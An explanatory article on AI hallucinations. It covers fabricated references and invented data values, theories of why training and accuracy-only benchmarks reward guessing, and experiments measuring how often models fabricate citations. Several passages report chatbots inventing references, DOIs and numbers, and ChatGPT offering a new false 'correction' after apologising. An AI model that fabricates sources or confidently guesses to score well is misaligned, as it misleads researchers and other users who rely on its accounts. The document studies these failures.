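# Fabricated Citations and Invented Data Values: How AI Hallucinations Differ from Ordinary Errors and How They Are Caught

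## What separates a fabrication from an ordinary mistake

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are programs that generate text piece by piece, choosing each piece by probabilities learned from a large body of text. Most of their output reads well and much of it is right, but some is false or unsupported and stated just as confidently. These false or unsupported statements are usually called hallucinations. Two kinds cause particular trouble in research, law and medicine: references to works that nobody wrote, and extracted values (numbers, dates or names that a model attributes to a given document) that the document does not contain.

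A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, it processes an enormous amount of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The developers have its internal numbers adjusted so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. To produce an answer, the program computes the probabilities for the next token from the text so far, picks one of the likelier tokens (usually with some randomness), adds it to the text and repeats the process.

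This loop does not look references up in a catalogue. When a reference comes next, the likely tokens are a surname, some initials, a title in the vocabulary of the field, a journal that publishes papers with such titles, a volume and a year. For a famous paper, cited thousands of times in the training text, the most likely continuation is usually the true one. For an obscure topic, many surnames and title words would fit about equally well, and the program still picks some. It produces numbers the same way. After "the mean age was", it adds two digits, whether or not anyone reported a mean age. Many chatbots now search the web or read an uploaded file first. This gives the model the right record, but the same loop still generates the answer and does not force it to match the record.

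Emsley (2023), in *ChatGPT*, described receiving false references while planning a study of brain changes under antipsychotic treatment. ChatGPT suggested that Emsley, who edits the journal *Schizophrenia*, look at the thalamus. Asked for supporting literature, it produced five references, some citing established researchers and reputable journals. The first was a real study that did not focus on the thalamus. Emsley could not trace three of the other four by author, title or journal, and their DOIs (permanent identifiers registered for publications) led to unrelated papers. When Emsley asked ChatGPT to check one of the references, it apologized and gave a "correct" version that was also wrong. A further attempt also failed.

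### Three questions

An ordinary error, such as a misprint, a misread digit or a name copied from the wrong line, departs from an identifiable original, and someone can trace it back there. A fabrication is a hallucination with no original behind it. Three questions help tell them apart: whether there is an original to compare the item with, whether someone could trace how the error happened, and whether anything about the item looks wrong.

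*An introduction to the theory of citing* (2006) lists a real article as M.V. Simkin and V.P. Roychowdhury, "Read before you cite!", Complex Systems, 14, 269 (2003). If a tired author typed 296 instead of 269, that would be an ordinary mistake, and anyone who compared the reference with the original would see the swapped digits. The error would start with one author's slip and could spread if others copied the reference. It would be hard to spot from the reference alone, although in a reference with a full page range the swap would often make the range run backwards. Readers could still find the article by its title, authors and volume.

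Suppose a model, asked for literature on the same subject, produces this citation: H. Tellander and R. Vossberg, "The afterlife of a misprint: how citation errors pass between physics papers", Complex Systems, 14, 355 (2003). There is no such article. The citation looks correct because the model chose each token to fit the ones before it. The journal is real, the volume and year agree, and people who study citation errors do write titles like that. But there is no original to compare it with, so correcting the page number would not help. Unlike the swapped digits, this error can't be traced back to a source. A developer with full access could list the probabilities from which the model drew each token, but the list would not lead to one.

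Errors in extracted values divide in much the same way. If a table gives 130 patients and the model's summary gives 180, a reader can find the cell and see what went wrong. But if the summary gives a mean age that the document never reports, the reader has no original figure to compare it with. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry*, a test of AI help with literature reviews, made a similar distinction, classifying invented content, including invented numbers, separately from omission, misclassification and misinterpretation.

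### Misprints, a phantom article and a planted disease

Ordinary errors can be traced so clearly that Simkin and Roychowdhury used them as evidence of copying. They looked at a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless that had about 4,300 citations by late 2002. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but only 45 of the misprints were distinct, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. The repeats point to copying because someone who misprints a four-digit page number has roughly a one in ten thousand chance of matching another author's wrong number by accident.

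Write N for the number of citations, T for the number with a misprint and D for the number of distinct misprints. At least T − D citers repeated someone else's slip. If the remaining D get the benefit of the doubt, the share R of citers who consulted the original is about D/T, or 45/196, which is 0.23. That is generous, because a copier can introduce a new misprint too. In the fuller model, each new citer finds the reference in a paper that already cites the original, then either goes to the original (with probability R) or copies the line (with probability 1 − R), and in both cases adds a new misprint with some small probability. In the long run this gives

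R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D),

which comes to 0.22. A correction for the limited number of citations lowers it to 0.17, hence the headline estimate that about 20 percent of citers read the original. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, extended the analysis to twelve papers and concluded that authors copy 70 to 90 percent of citations from other reference lists, although the formula above gave anything from 11 to 58 percent readers for single papers.

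The evidence that people copy references is strong. It is weaker evidence that they haven't read the papers they cite, since someone can read a paper and still copy its reference from somewhere else. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that, before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as typing it from the original, and that a reader who had used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the misprint. They concede that this "cannot be rigorously proved".

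A work that does not exist can also have a history. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) investigated an article by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, "The art of writing a scientific article", supposedly published in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications* in 2000. Kroonenberg, a Dutch statistician, came across the reference in a journal's author guidelines and looked it up because he had once had a colleague named Van de Geer. Some details looked wrong. A journal with almost the same name existed, but it had only started in 2002, and 163 volumes was a lot for a field where journals normally publish one volume a year. The second author seemed never to have published anything else.

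The publisher Elsevier had made up the reference to show authors how to format theirs. By October 2017, the citation database Web of Science listed 398 works that cited it, nearly 90 percent of them conference papers. Harzing found a conference template that still listed the sample reference, which authors had apparently left in when they typed over the template. Two years later, Harzing (2019), in *The phantom reference strikes again*, put the count above 500. So a reference can be an ordinary error even when no search finds the cited work. Hundreds of papers reproduced this one from an existing sample.

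Chatbots can pass on traceable errors like this. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted without peer review. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she listed the clues they left: a lead author whose name translates as "the Lying Loser", a university in a city that does not exist, thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and a statement that the entire paper was fiction.

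Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reproduces some chatbot answers from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light. Some answers came from questions that mentioned only symptoms, but Osmanovic Thunström found that the chatbots suggested conjunctivitis and allergies first and bixonimania only after those were ruled out. A peer-reviewed article then cited the invented condition as an emerging one, presumably because its authors had not read the preprint.

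These answers were false, but the chatbots had not fabricated them. They were repeating text that the researchers had written. How that text got from the posts into the answers is less certain. Osmanovic Thunström built the test around Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training. But the posts were at most a few months old when the answers appeared, which live web search would explain better than training. The answers left out the jokes in the preprints, so a user who saw only the chatbot's answer missed the warning they gave.

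### Rival names

Researchers disagree about what to call these fabrications. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases, collected 333 definitions of "AI hallucination" and found no consistent meaning. In computer vision, around 2000, the word had a fairly positive sense and described a program adding pixels to make a blurred picture more useful. Psychiatric researchers have since objected that a language model has no senses and so cannot misperceive anything, and that the metaphor adds to the stigma of schizophrenia.

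Emsley also rejects the word "hallucination" and prefers "fabrication" and "falsification". The United States Office of Research Integrity defines fabrication as making up data or results, and falsification as manipulating, changing or omitting them. Both terms fit Emsley's experience with ChatGPT, which produced untraceable references and misreported real papers. But they come from the definition of research misconduct, where someone is to blame, and Emsley allows that "confabulation" would be better if one assumes no malice. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* uses "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the input, the cited sources or verifiable information, and "fabrication" for creating evidence that does not exist, without implying human-like intent.

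*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" in a narrower, technical sense, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with details that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model is asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. The definition excludes systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them. This suits the paper's method, which detects confabulations by measuring how much repeated answers differ in meaning.

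Confabulation and fabrication can occur separately, although some later work, such as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, treats the terms as synonyms, at least for short answers. A model that names KRAS G12D by chance has confabulated, but it hasn't invented anything, because the mutation is real. If a model produced the same nonexistent article on every run, it would be fabricating but not confabulating.

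"Bullshit" is the broadest of the proposed terms. Researchers at the University of Glasgow suggested it in 2024, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth, because they held that chatbots merely predict words. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, replies that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, which a chatbot lacks. Routledge adds that a model can track truth indirectly, much as a compass helps people find geographic north by following the magnetic field. For example, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the true one. That seems right, and it is why models do better with famous papers than with obscure ones. The label gives people a reason to check all of a model's references, but it doesn't help them tell which are bad, because it covers the correct ones as much as the invented ones.

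Maleki and colleagues note that researchers on automatic summarization also divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source document, and extrinsic ones, which add something the document neither supports nor contradicts. The figure of 180 patients in place of 130 is intrinsic, and the invented mean age is extrinsic. Many fabricated values are extrinsic, but fabrication and extrinsic hallucination are not the same category, because the division depends on how the output compares with the document, not on where it came from. An extrinsic addition may even be true, if the training text happened to contain the fact. A number that a model makes up for a cell it could not read will usually contradict the cell, which makes it intrinsic even though it can't be explained as a misread digit.

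### Where the line blurs

A chimeric reference combines parts of real publications into one that does not exist. Emsley cites a test in which 21 of 35 generated references were such mixtures. How much of a reference must be wrong before it counts as fabricated is a matter of convention, and the choice affects the totals. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* graded references on a scale where 1 or more meant some hallucination and 3 meant fabrication. Of the thirty references on blood pressure management after brain hemorrhage, 56.7 percent had something wrong with them, but only 6.7 percent counted as fabricated.

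A model that gives the same false answer every time may be repeating a misconception from its training text, which is an ordinary error with a long history, or it may be reliably producing the same invention. The answers alone are not enough to tell which. Once someone publishes an invented reference, other authors can copy it, and each copy then has an earlier source, as with the Van der Geer article.

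Some errors cannot be traced to their source. Harzing could explain how the sample reference got into reference lists, but not how it came to support statements about semiconductors or cancer drug resistance in established journals. She suspected numbered citations combined with a bug in the typesetting software, but was still baffled in 2019. Language model errors generally pose this problem, because the training text is vast and outsiders can rarely search it. Failing to find an original therefore does not prove that there never was one. There is less doubt for references, since publishers and libraries keep records of most scholarly work, and almost none for values extracted from a document, because one can read the whole document.

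Four kinds of check are in use. A plausibility check tests whether an item looks right, without opening its source. An existence check uses independent records, such as DOI registers and library catalogues, to test whether a cited work exists as described. A support check involves reading the cited work to see whether it supports the claim. A source check compares an extracted value with the place in the document where it is supposed to appear.

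## Theory: why training produces well-formed falsehoods

A model that picks likely tokens one after another can produce a reference to a work that doesn't exist. But training adjusts the model to match real text, so it is less obvious why so many falsehoods survive it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a two-part explanation, consisting of a theorem about the first stage of training and an argument about how developers grade their models afterwards. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised both parts for the journal Nature in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

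"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with questions about Adam Kalai, one of its authors. Asked for his birthday in May 2025 and told to reply only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01 in three attempts. The real date is in autumn. The paper also reports what three chatbots gave as the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2002), DeepSeek "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" (Harvard, 2005) and Llama "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" (MIT, 2007). The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). All three invented answers are plausible, and ChatGPT's has the right university.

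### From writing to judging

Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces a base model. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model that fits its pretraining text well will write some falsehoods, even if that text contains no errors. A model could avoid them by answering "I don't know" to everything or by reciting training documents word for word, but either would be a poor match for the full range of real text, and pretraining is designed to produce a close match.

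The theorem compares writing with judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine an exam in which half the items are true statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can sit this exam because it assigns a probability to every string. If there are E plausible errors, the rule is to mark a string as valid when its probability is above 1/E and as an error otherwise. The result is

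error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ.

The error rate is the probability that the model writes something false, and the misclassification rate is the share of the exam it gets wrong. V/E is the number of valid strings divided by the number of erroneous ones, which is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all the strings it puts above the cut-off and how often those strings occur in real text. This is a bit like checking whether a weather forecaster's average predicted chance of rain matches the share of days on which it rains.

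The proof covers the two kinds of mistake the model can make on the exam. The first is putting a false string above the cut-off. That string makes up 1/(2E) of the exam, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/E, which is at least twice as much. The second is putting true strings below the cut-off. If these make up a share q of real text, they add q/2 to its exam error. A calibrated model gives a total probability of about q to everything below the cut-off. The true strings there account for at most V/E of that, since there are at most V of them and each gets at most 1/E. The rest, at least q − V/E − δ, goes to falsehoods.

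A birthday that appears nowhere in the training text shows how tight the bound can be. If we leave "I don't know" aside for now and assume the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365, every date falls below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model marks them all as errors on the exam. Its only mistake is the true date, but that date makes up half the exam, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. No date lies above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. A model that picks a date at random is also wrong 99.7 percent of the time.

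For spelling, the misclassification rate is close to zero, so the theorem does not imply frequent spelling errors. The patterns that separate "Greetings" from "Greatings" recur across the training text, so a model can learn them and apply them to words it has rarely processed. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so learning a thousand of them does not help a model predict another. Some facts, such as the capitals of countries, are just as arbitrary but appear so often in the training text that models get them right.

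A model can also miss a pattern that does exist. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model processes the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spells the word and correctly answers 1. Kalai and colleagues call DeepSeek-V3's kind of failure a poor model, which also matters for references.

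The argument depends on δ being small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave the strings above the cut-off too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down would improve its fit, so a model that has finished training should have little left to gain that way. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after later training.

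### Facts seen once

A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the combined probability of the facts that a body of text leaves out. The share of a sample made up of items that occur exactly once is roughly the chance that the next draw will be something new. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applied this method to training text, and the 2025 paper extends the result to cover questions and the answer "I don't know".

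Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these statements are the only mention of that person's birthday, perhaps in an obituary. Then about 20 percent of further birthday questions, if they follow the same distribution, will concern people whose birthdays the text never gives. The model can only guess these, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. It may have memorized the birthdays that appear once, but the number of them is still an estimate of how many questions will concern birthdays that don't appear at all.

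The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99 percent, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the once-seen share and N the number of training examples. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the 20 percent shrinks to 18. With one million it shrinks to under 8, so the round figure needs a lot of data behind it. Adding honest "I don't know"s to the training text does not solve the problem either. They record what the writers did not know, which has little to do with what the model failed to learn.

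Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations and found that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the once-seen share. They then gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 percent of the total, which worsened calibration and in some cases halved hallucination. This fits the formula, in which a larger δ lowers the floor.

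### What a reference is made of

Some parts of a reference follow patterns, as spelling does, while others are arbitrary facts, like a person's birthday. The format follows rules that appear in countless reference lists. Journals cover particular subjects, volume numbers increase over time, and titles in the same field share vocabulary. Most of a DOI is predictable too. The one for the Nature article by Kalai and colleagues starts with 10.1038, the publisher's prefix, followed by s41586 for the journal and 026 for the year. Only the ending, 10549-w, is unique to this article. A model has to learn that ending separately, along with the fact that these four people wrote a paper with this title.

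A model that has learned the patterns of references but not their details will get the format right and fill the gaps with likely guesses. The invented article by Tellander and Vossberg had this mix. This would also explain the DOIs that led Emsley to unrelated papers, since a real prefix with a guessed ending may well form another article's DOI. Guessing well doesn't help much, because every part of a reference has to be right. If a model had a 50 percent chance of getting each of five arbitrary parts right, and the guesses were independent, only about 3 percent of its references would be correct.

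The once-seen-facts bound applies less naturally to invented references. Kalai and Vempala noted in 2023 that references would not often be once-seen facts, and the Nature version gives the reason: authors publicize their work, so it appears on home pages, CVs and publication servers and in other papers. The bound therefore implies only a low minimum rate of invented references, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a poor model could be to blame, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. This seems plausible to me, but they do not measure it.

 

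Kalai and Vempala's reasoning also concerns the average paper, whereas a request for support on a narrow point, like Emsley's, leads toward work that few people mention. Experiments have linked a paper's citation count to how well models recall it. Kalai and Vempala were fairly hopeful that changes to pretraining could be enough to correct invented references, because the facts are not really scarce.

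The bound fits extracted values even less well. If a table gives 130 patients and the model writes 180, the correct number was in its input, so the error is more like miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. If the document reports no mean age, the model should say so. Whether it does depends largely on what its developers did after pretraining.

### Exams without a penalty

Developers train a base model further, partly to stop it from stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks, the standard question sets for comparing models, work against this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining, so a model tuned to such tests can be expected to guess. Of ten influential benchmarks they reviewed in June 2025, nine gave no credit for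 "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its scale could still rate an abstention below a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

The Nature version by Kalai and colleagues compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right when told always to answer | 21.8% | 20.2% |

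Anyone who looked only at accuracy would choose o4-mini, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. The last row suggests that GPT-5-mini scored lower because it abstained, not because it had learned less.

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. For a confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model with a probability c of being right can then expect

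c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A guess at 50 percent confidence has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so it pays to abstain. At 80 percent the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and it pays to answer.

The American SAT once penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose also telling the model about the penalty, and building it into the benchmarks developers already care about instead of another hallucination test. In February 2026 they tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, together with a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares its two answers and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary accuracy grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score, Gemini's from 0.71 to 0.61. With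 a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised every score, Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had refused every question.

### How far the argument reaches

The theorem covers base models, which few people use directly, and Kalai and colleagues state that hallucination is inevitable only for these models. A program that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be badly calibrated as a model of text. Later training also disturbs calibration, so the 20 percent figure does not predict how often a finished chatbot will hallucinate.

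When a benchmark gives no credit for abstaining, guessing scores better, which the 2025 paper admits is nearly trivial. The less obvious claim is that benchmark scores influence developers and so cause hallucinations to persist. The two papers support this claim by describing the incentives and showing that a known safeguard scores better under different grading rules. They do not show that any developer dropped such a safeguard because of the old rules, or that new rules have made a released model more honest.

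The mathematics also simplifies what a fact is. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's original framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object to the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Training sets with more facts that appeared only once led to more correct discoveries. References are also partly predictable, since people keep the same coauthors and subjects for years. A guessed reference can therefore be right more often than chance, but every part of it still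 has to be correct.

Other theorists think hallucination is inevitable for any model. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, list all possible models and all possible inputs, and define the truth so that the first model is wrong about the first input, the second about the second, and so on. This shows only that the truth can be defined so that each model gets something wrong, not how often models get real questions wrong. The argument also counts "I don't know" as a failure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, agrees that accuracy will never reach 100 percent but replies that models can abstain, so much of the dispute is about whether an abstention is an error. Mohsin and colleagues' point about capacity is more relevant to references. A model of finite size has to compress what it learns, and arbitrary details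 such as dates and numbers compress badly.

Search matters more than any of this because it can put the correct record in the prompt. But Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

### Whether abstaining pays yet

Developers have begun to treat a wrong answer as worse than no answer. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't assign numerical values to them. Anthropic has reported a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so guessing improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50 percent. The count of nine benchmarks in ten dates from June 2025 and may not hold for the leaderboards of late 2026.

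Models differ widely in how readily they abstain. In spring 2026, the website Live in the Future reported figures from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that separates wrong answers from abstentions. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The rate was 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, although GPT-5.5 had the highest general intelligence score of the three. Newer models have since replaced them. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 made-up species names and explicitly allowed the reply "NA". The models still classified the nonexistent microbes in 33.6 percent of replies. The rate was 0.5 percent for GPT-5-nano and 92 percent for a small Llama model.

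A model can abstain more often without responding to the stated penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four small open models in November 2026. At a threshold of t = 0.75, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by less than one percentage point. When forced to answer, the models were right on 35 to 61 percent of questions, so many of the abstentions must have replaced correct answers. Even when Moon supplied the probability that an answer was right, the threshold barely affected the models' decisions.

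These were small models, and the larger ones in the Nature experiment did respond to the penalty. Larger models may also have a usable signal of their own confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain, and Moon reports that confidence predicted abstention and, in one model, drove it. But GPT-4o, told to answer whenever it was more than 10 percent confident, still abstained on 47 percent of questions.

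Moon also had a separate program, rather than the model, decide whether to answer. The program took the model's estimate of the probability that its answer was true, corrected it using questions with known answers, and compared it with t. At t = 0.5, this worked better than instructing the model to answer or abstain. At t = 0.75, it worked worse when Moon made the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another.

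## Experiments: models asked for references from memory

The most direct way to measure how often models invent references is to ask for some and look each one up. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. They asked each model to write short papers on 42 topics typical of first-year university work, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge, and to cite at least five scholarly sources in each. They then searched for all 636 references in library catalogues, Google Scholar and other databases. If they couldn't find a work, they browsed the journal issue that should have contained it.

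Walters and Wilder found that 55 percent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 percent of GPT-4's were fabricated. They counted a reference as real if its title and authors roughly matched an existing work, even if the year or page numbers were wrong. Among the real references, 43 percent of GPT-3.5's and 24 percent of GPT-4's had errors of that kind. Nearly all the fabricated articles named a real journal. Both models invented 70 percent of the book chapters they cited, though there were only 33 chapters in all.

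Two years later, *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o a similar prompt about three mental disorders that researchers have studied to different degrees. GPT-4o fabricated 35 of the 176 references (19.9 percent). The rate was 6 percent for major depression, 28 percent for binge eating disorder and 29 percent for body dysmorphic disorder, which fits the idea that models do better on subjects that come up often in their training text. But the test covered only six reviews, two per disorder, so one unusual answer could shift the results a lot. Narrower questions had mixed effects. When the review was about digital treatments instead of the disorder in general, the rate rose from 17 to 46 percent for binge eating disorder but fell from 32 to 24 percent for body dysmorphic disorder.

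GPT-4o supplied a DOI for 33 of the fabricated references. Of those DOIs, 21 led to unrelated articles, as Emsley's had, and 12 did not work.

### Ten models and three kinds of prompt

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models, mostly small or mid-sized, on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Naser asked for the most influential papers on each topic (the "seminal" framing) and, separately, for significant advances from 2020 to 2025 (the "recent" framing), and repeated each request three times. A program looked up each reference in three databases and scored the best match from 0 to 100 on title, authors and year. References scoring below 80 counted as hallucinated.

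Of 69,557 references, 41.7 percent fell below that line. GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate, 11.4 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the highest, 56.8 percent. Naser also reports 74.1 percent for the recent framing and 55.0 percent for the seminal one. These figures cannot all describe the same set of references, because an overall rate can't be lower than the rates of both its parts. According to the paper's appendix, Naser gave the models a list of candidate papers in some prompts and asked them to pick five. The 69,557 references seem to include these picks, while the framing rates seem to cover only references from memory.

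The supplied lists affect how to read the rates for individual models. The design implies 6,060 responses from memory, 6,060 with a supplied list and 3,030 from a control condition. If the models picked five papers each time, about 30,000 of the references came from a list. GPT-5-mini gave only 3,555 references in total, and up to 3,030 of those could have been picked from a list. Its low rate may be due more to the lists than to better memory.

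The cut-off of 80, on the other hand, makes the rates look too high. Naser used another model with web search to check 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found 71 of them were real. If everything in that range counts as real, the overall rate drops to 17.4 percent, and the rates for individual models range from 9.3 to 23.8 percent. So more than half of the references that the headline figures count as hallucinated were probably real papers with some details wrong.

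The differences between rates are more reliable than the rates themselves. All ten models did worse when asked for recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. The rate was 26.6 percent for AI topics and 50.1 percent for structural engineering, a field that publishes mainly in subscription journals and so probably appears less in training text. Newer models were not always better, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had a higher rate than Haiku 3.5 at both cut-offs.

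None of the 3,030 control responses contained a reference, and Naser concludes that models fabricate references because people ask for them. But the control prompt told the models not to cite anything, so the result mainly shows that they followed the instruction. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* varied how strict the citation requirements were across 36 documents from four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1. Stricter requirements were associated with more invalid references. Without any requirements, the systems made unsupported claims more often.

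### Recent papers and famous papers

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) tested recency more cleanly in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, because they supplied no lists. They gave four models 144 research questions under five sets of instructions and checked 17,443 references against two databases. With no special instructions, they could verify 38.1 percent of Claude Sonnet's references and 23.5 percent of GPT-4o's. When they asked for papers from a set range of years, typically the last five up to 2025, these figures fell to 11.9 and 1.9 percent. The models made up papers to fit the requested dates. Fewer than 3 percent of the references fell outside the range, so a user who checked only the dates would have found almost nothing wrong.

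Zhao and colleagues labelled a reference "unresolved" if it partly matched a database record, and this was the largest group in most conditions. When they checked 35 unresolved references by hand, they found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real. They could not determine whether the other 15 were real.

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern across publication years. They asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and extracted 331,809, about half of which had titles with no match. The share of invalid references rose from 27.6 percent among those dated 2000 to 98.75 percent among those dated 2025. The models were released between December 2024 and September 2025, so their training text could have contained few or no papers from 2025.

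The models differed enormously:

| Model | Invalid references |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 23.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 41.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 71.9% |
| UI-TARS | 78.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.0% |
| Phi-4 | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan A13B | 94.9% |

Even the best model, DeepSeek, was unreliable in some fields: its rate was 2.6 percent in computer vision but 52.5 percent in a catch-all category for other computer science. Grok's references on artificial intelligence were all invalid, and Xu and colleagues found that most of them combined parts of the sample papers in the prompt. Some of the differences between models may therefore come from how they handled this prompt.

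Age matters partly because older papers have had more time to collect citations. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty computer science topics and compared the answers with Google Scholar. Fifteen of the 100 references were completely right, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing. Among the references that matched a real paper, those to more frequently cited papers were closer to the true record, with a correlation of 0.75 between textual similarity and the logarithm of the citation count. Accuracy began to rise steeply at around 90 citations, and above about 1,250 GPT-4.1 often reproduced the record almost word for word. These thresholds are rough because they come from one model and a small sample, but the trend is strong and fits the theory that often-repeated facts are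 easier to learn.

### How an invented reference is put together

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) collected about 108,000 references by asking nine open models for 5, 10 or 15 at a time on 50 computer science topics in eight citation styles. They checked each part of a reference separately, because one part can be wrong while the others are right. They compared the references with the database OpenAlex and had a model with web search recheck those that did not fully match. Two experts reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 93 percent of them.

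The table shows how often two of the models got each part right:

| | Qwen2.5-32B, 5 references | Qwen2.5-32B, 15 references | Mistral Small 24B, 5 references | Mistral Small 24B, 15 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 16.0% | 13.1% | 15.4% | 8.2% |
| Journal or conference | 39.8% | 38.6% | 33.2% | 25.5% |
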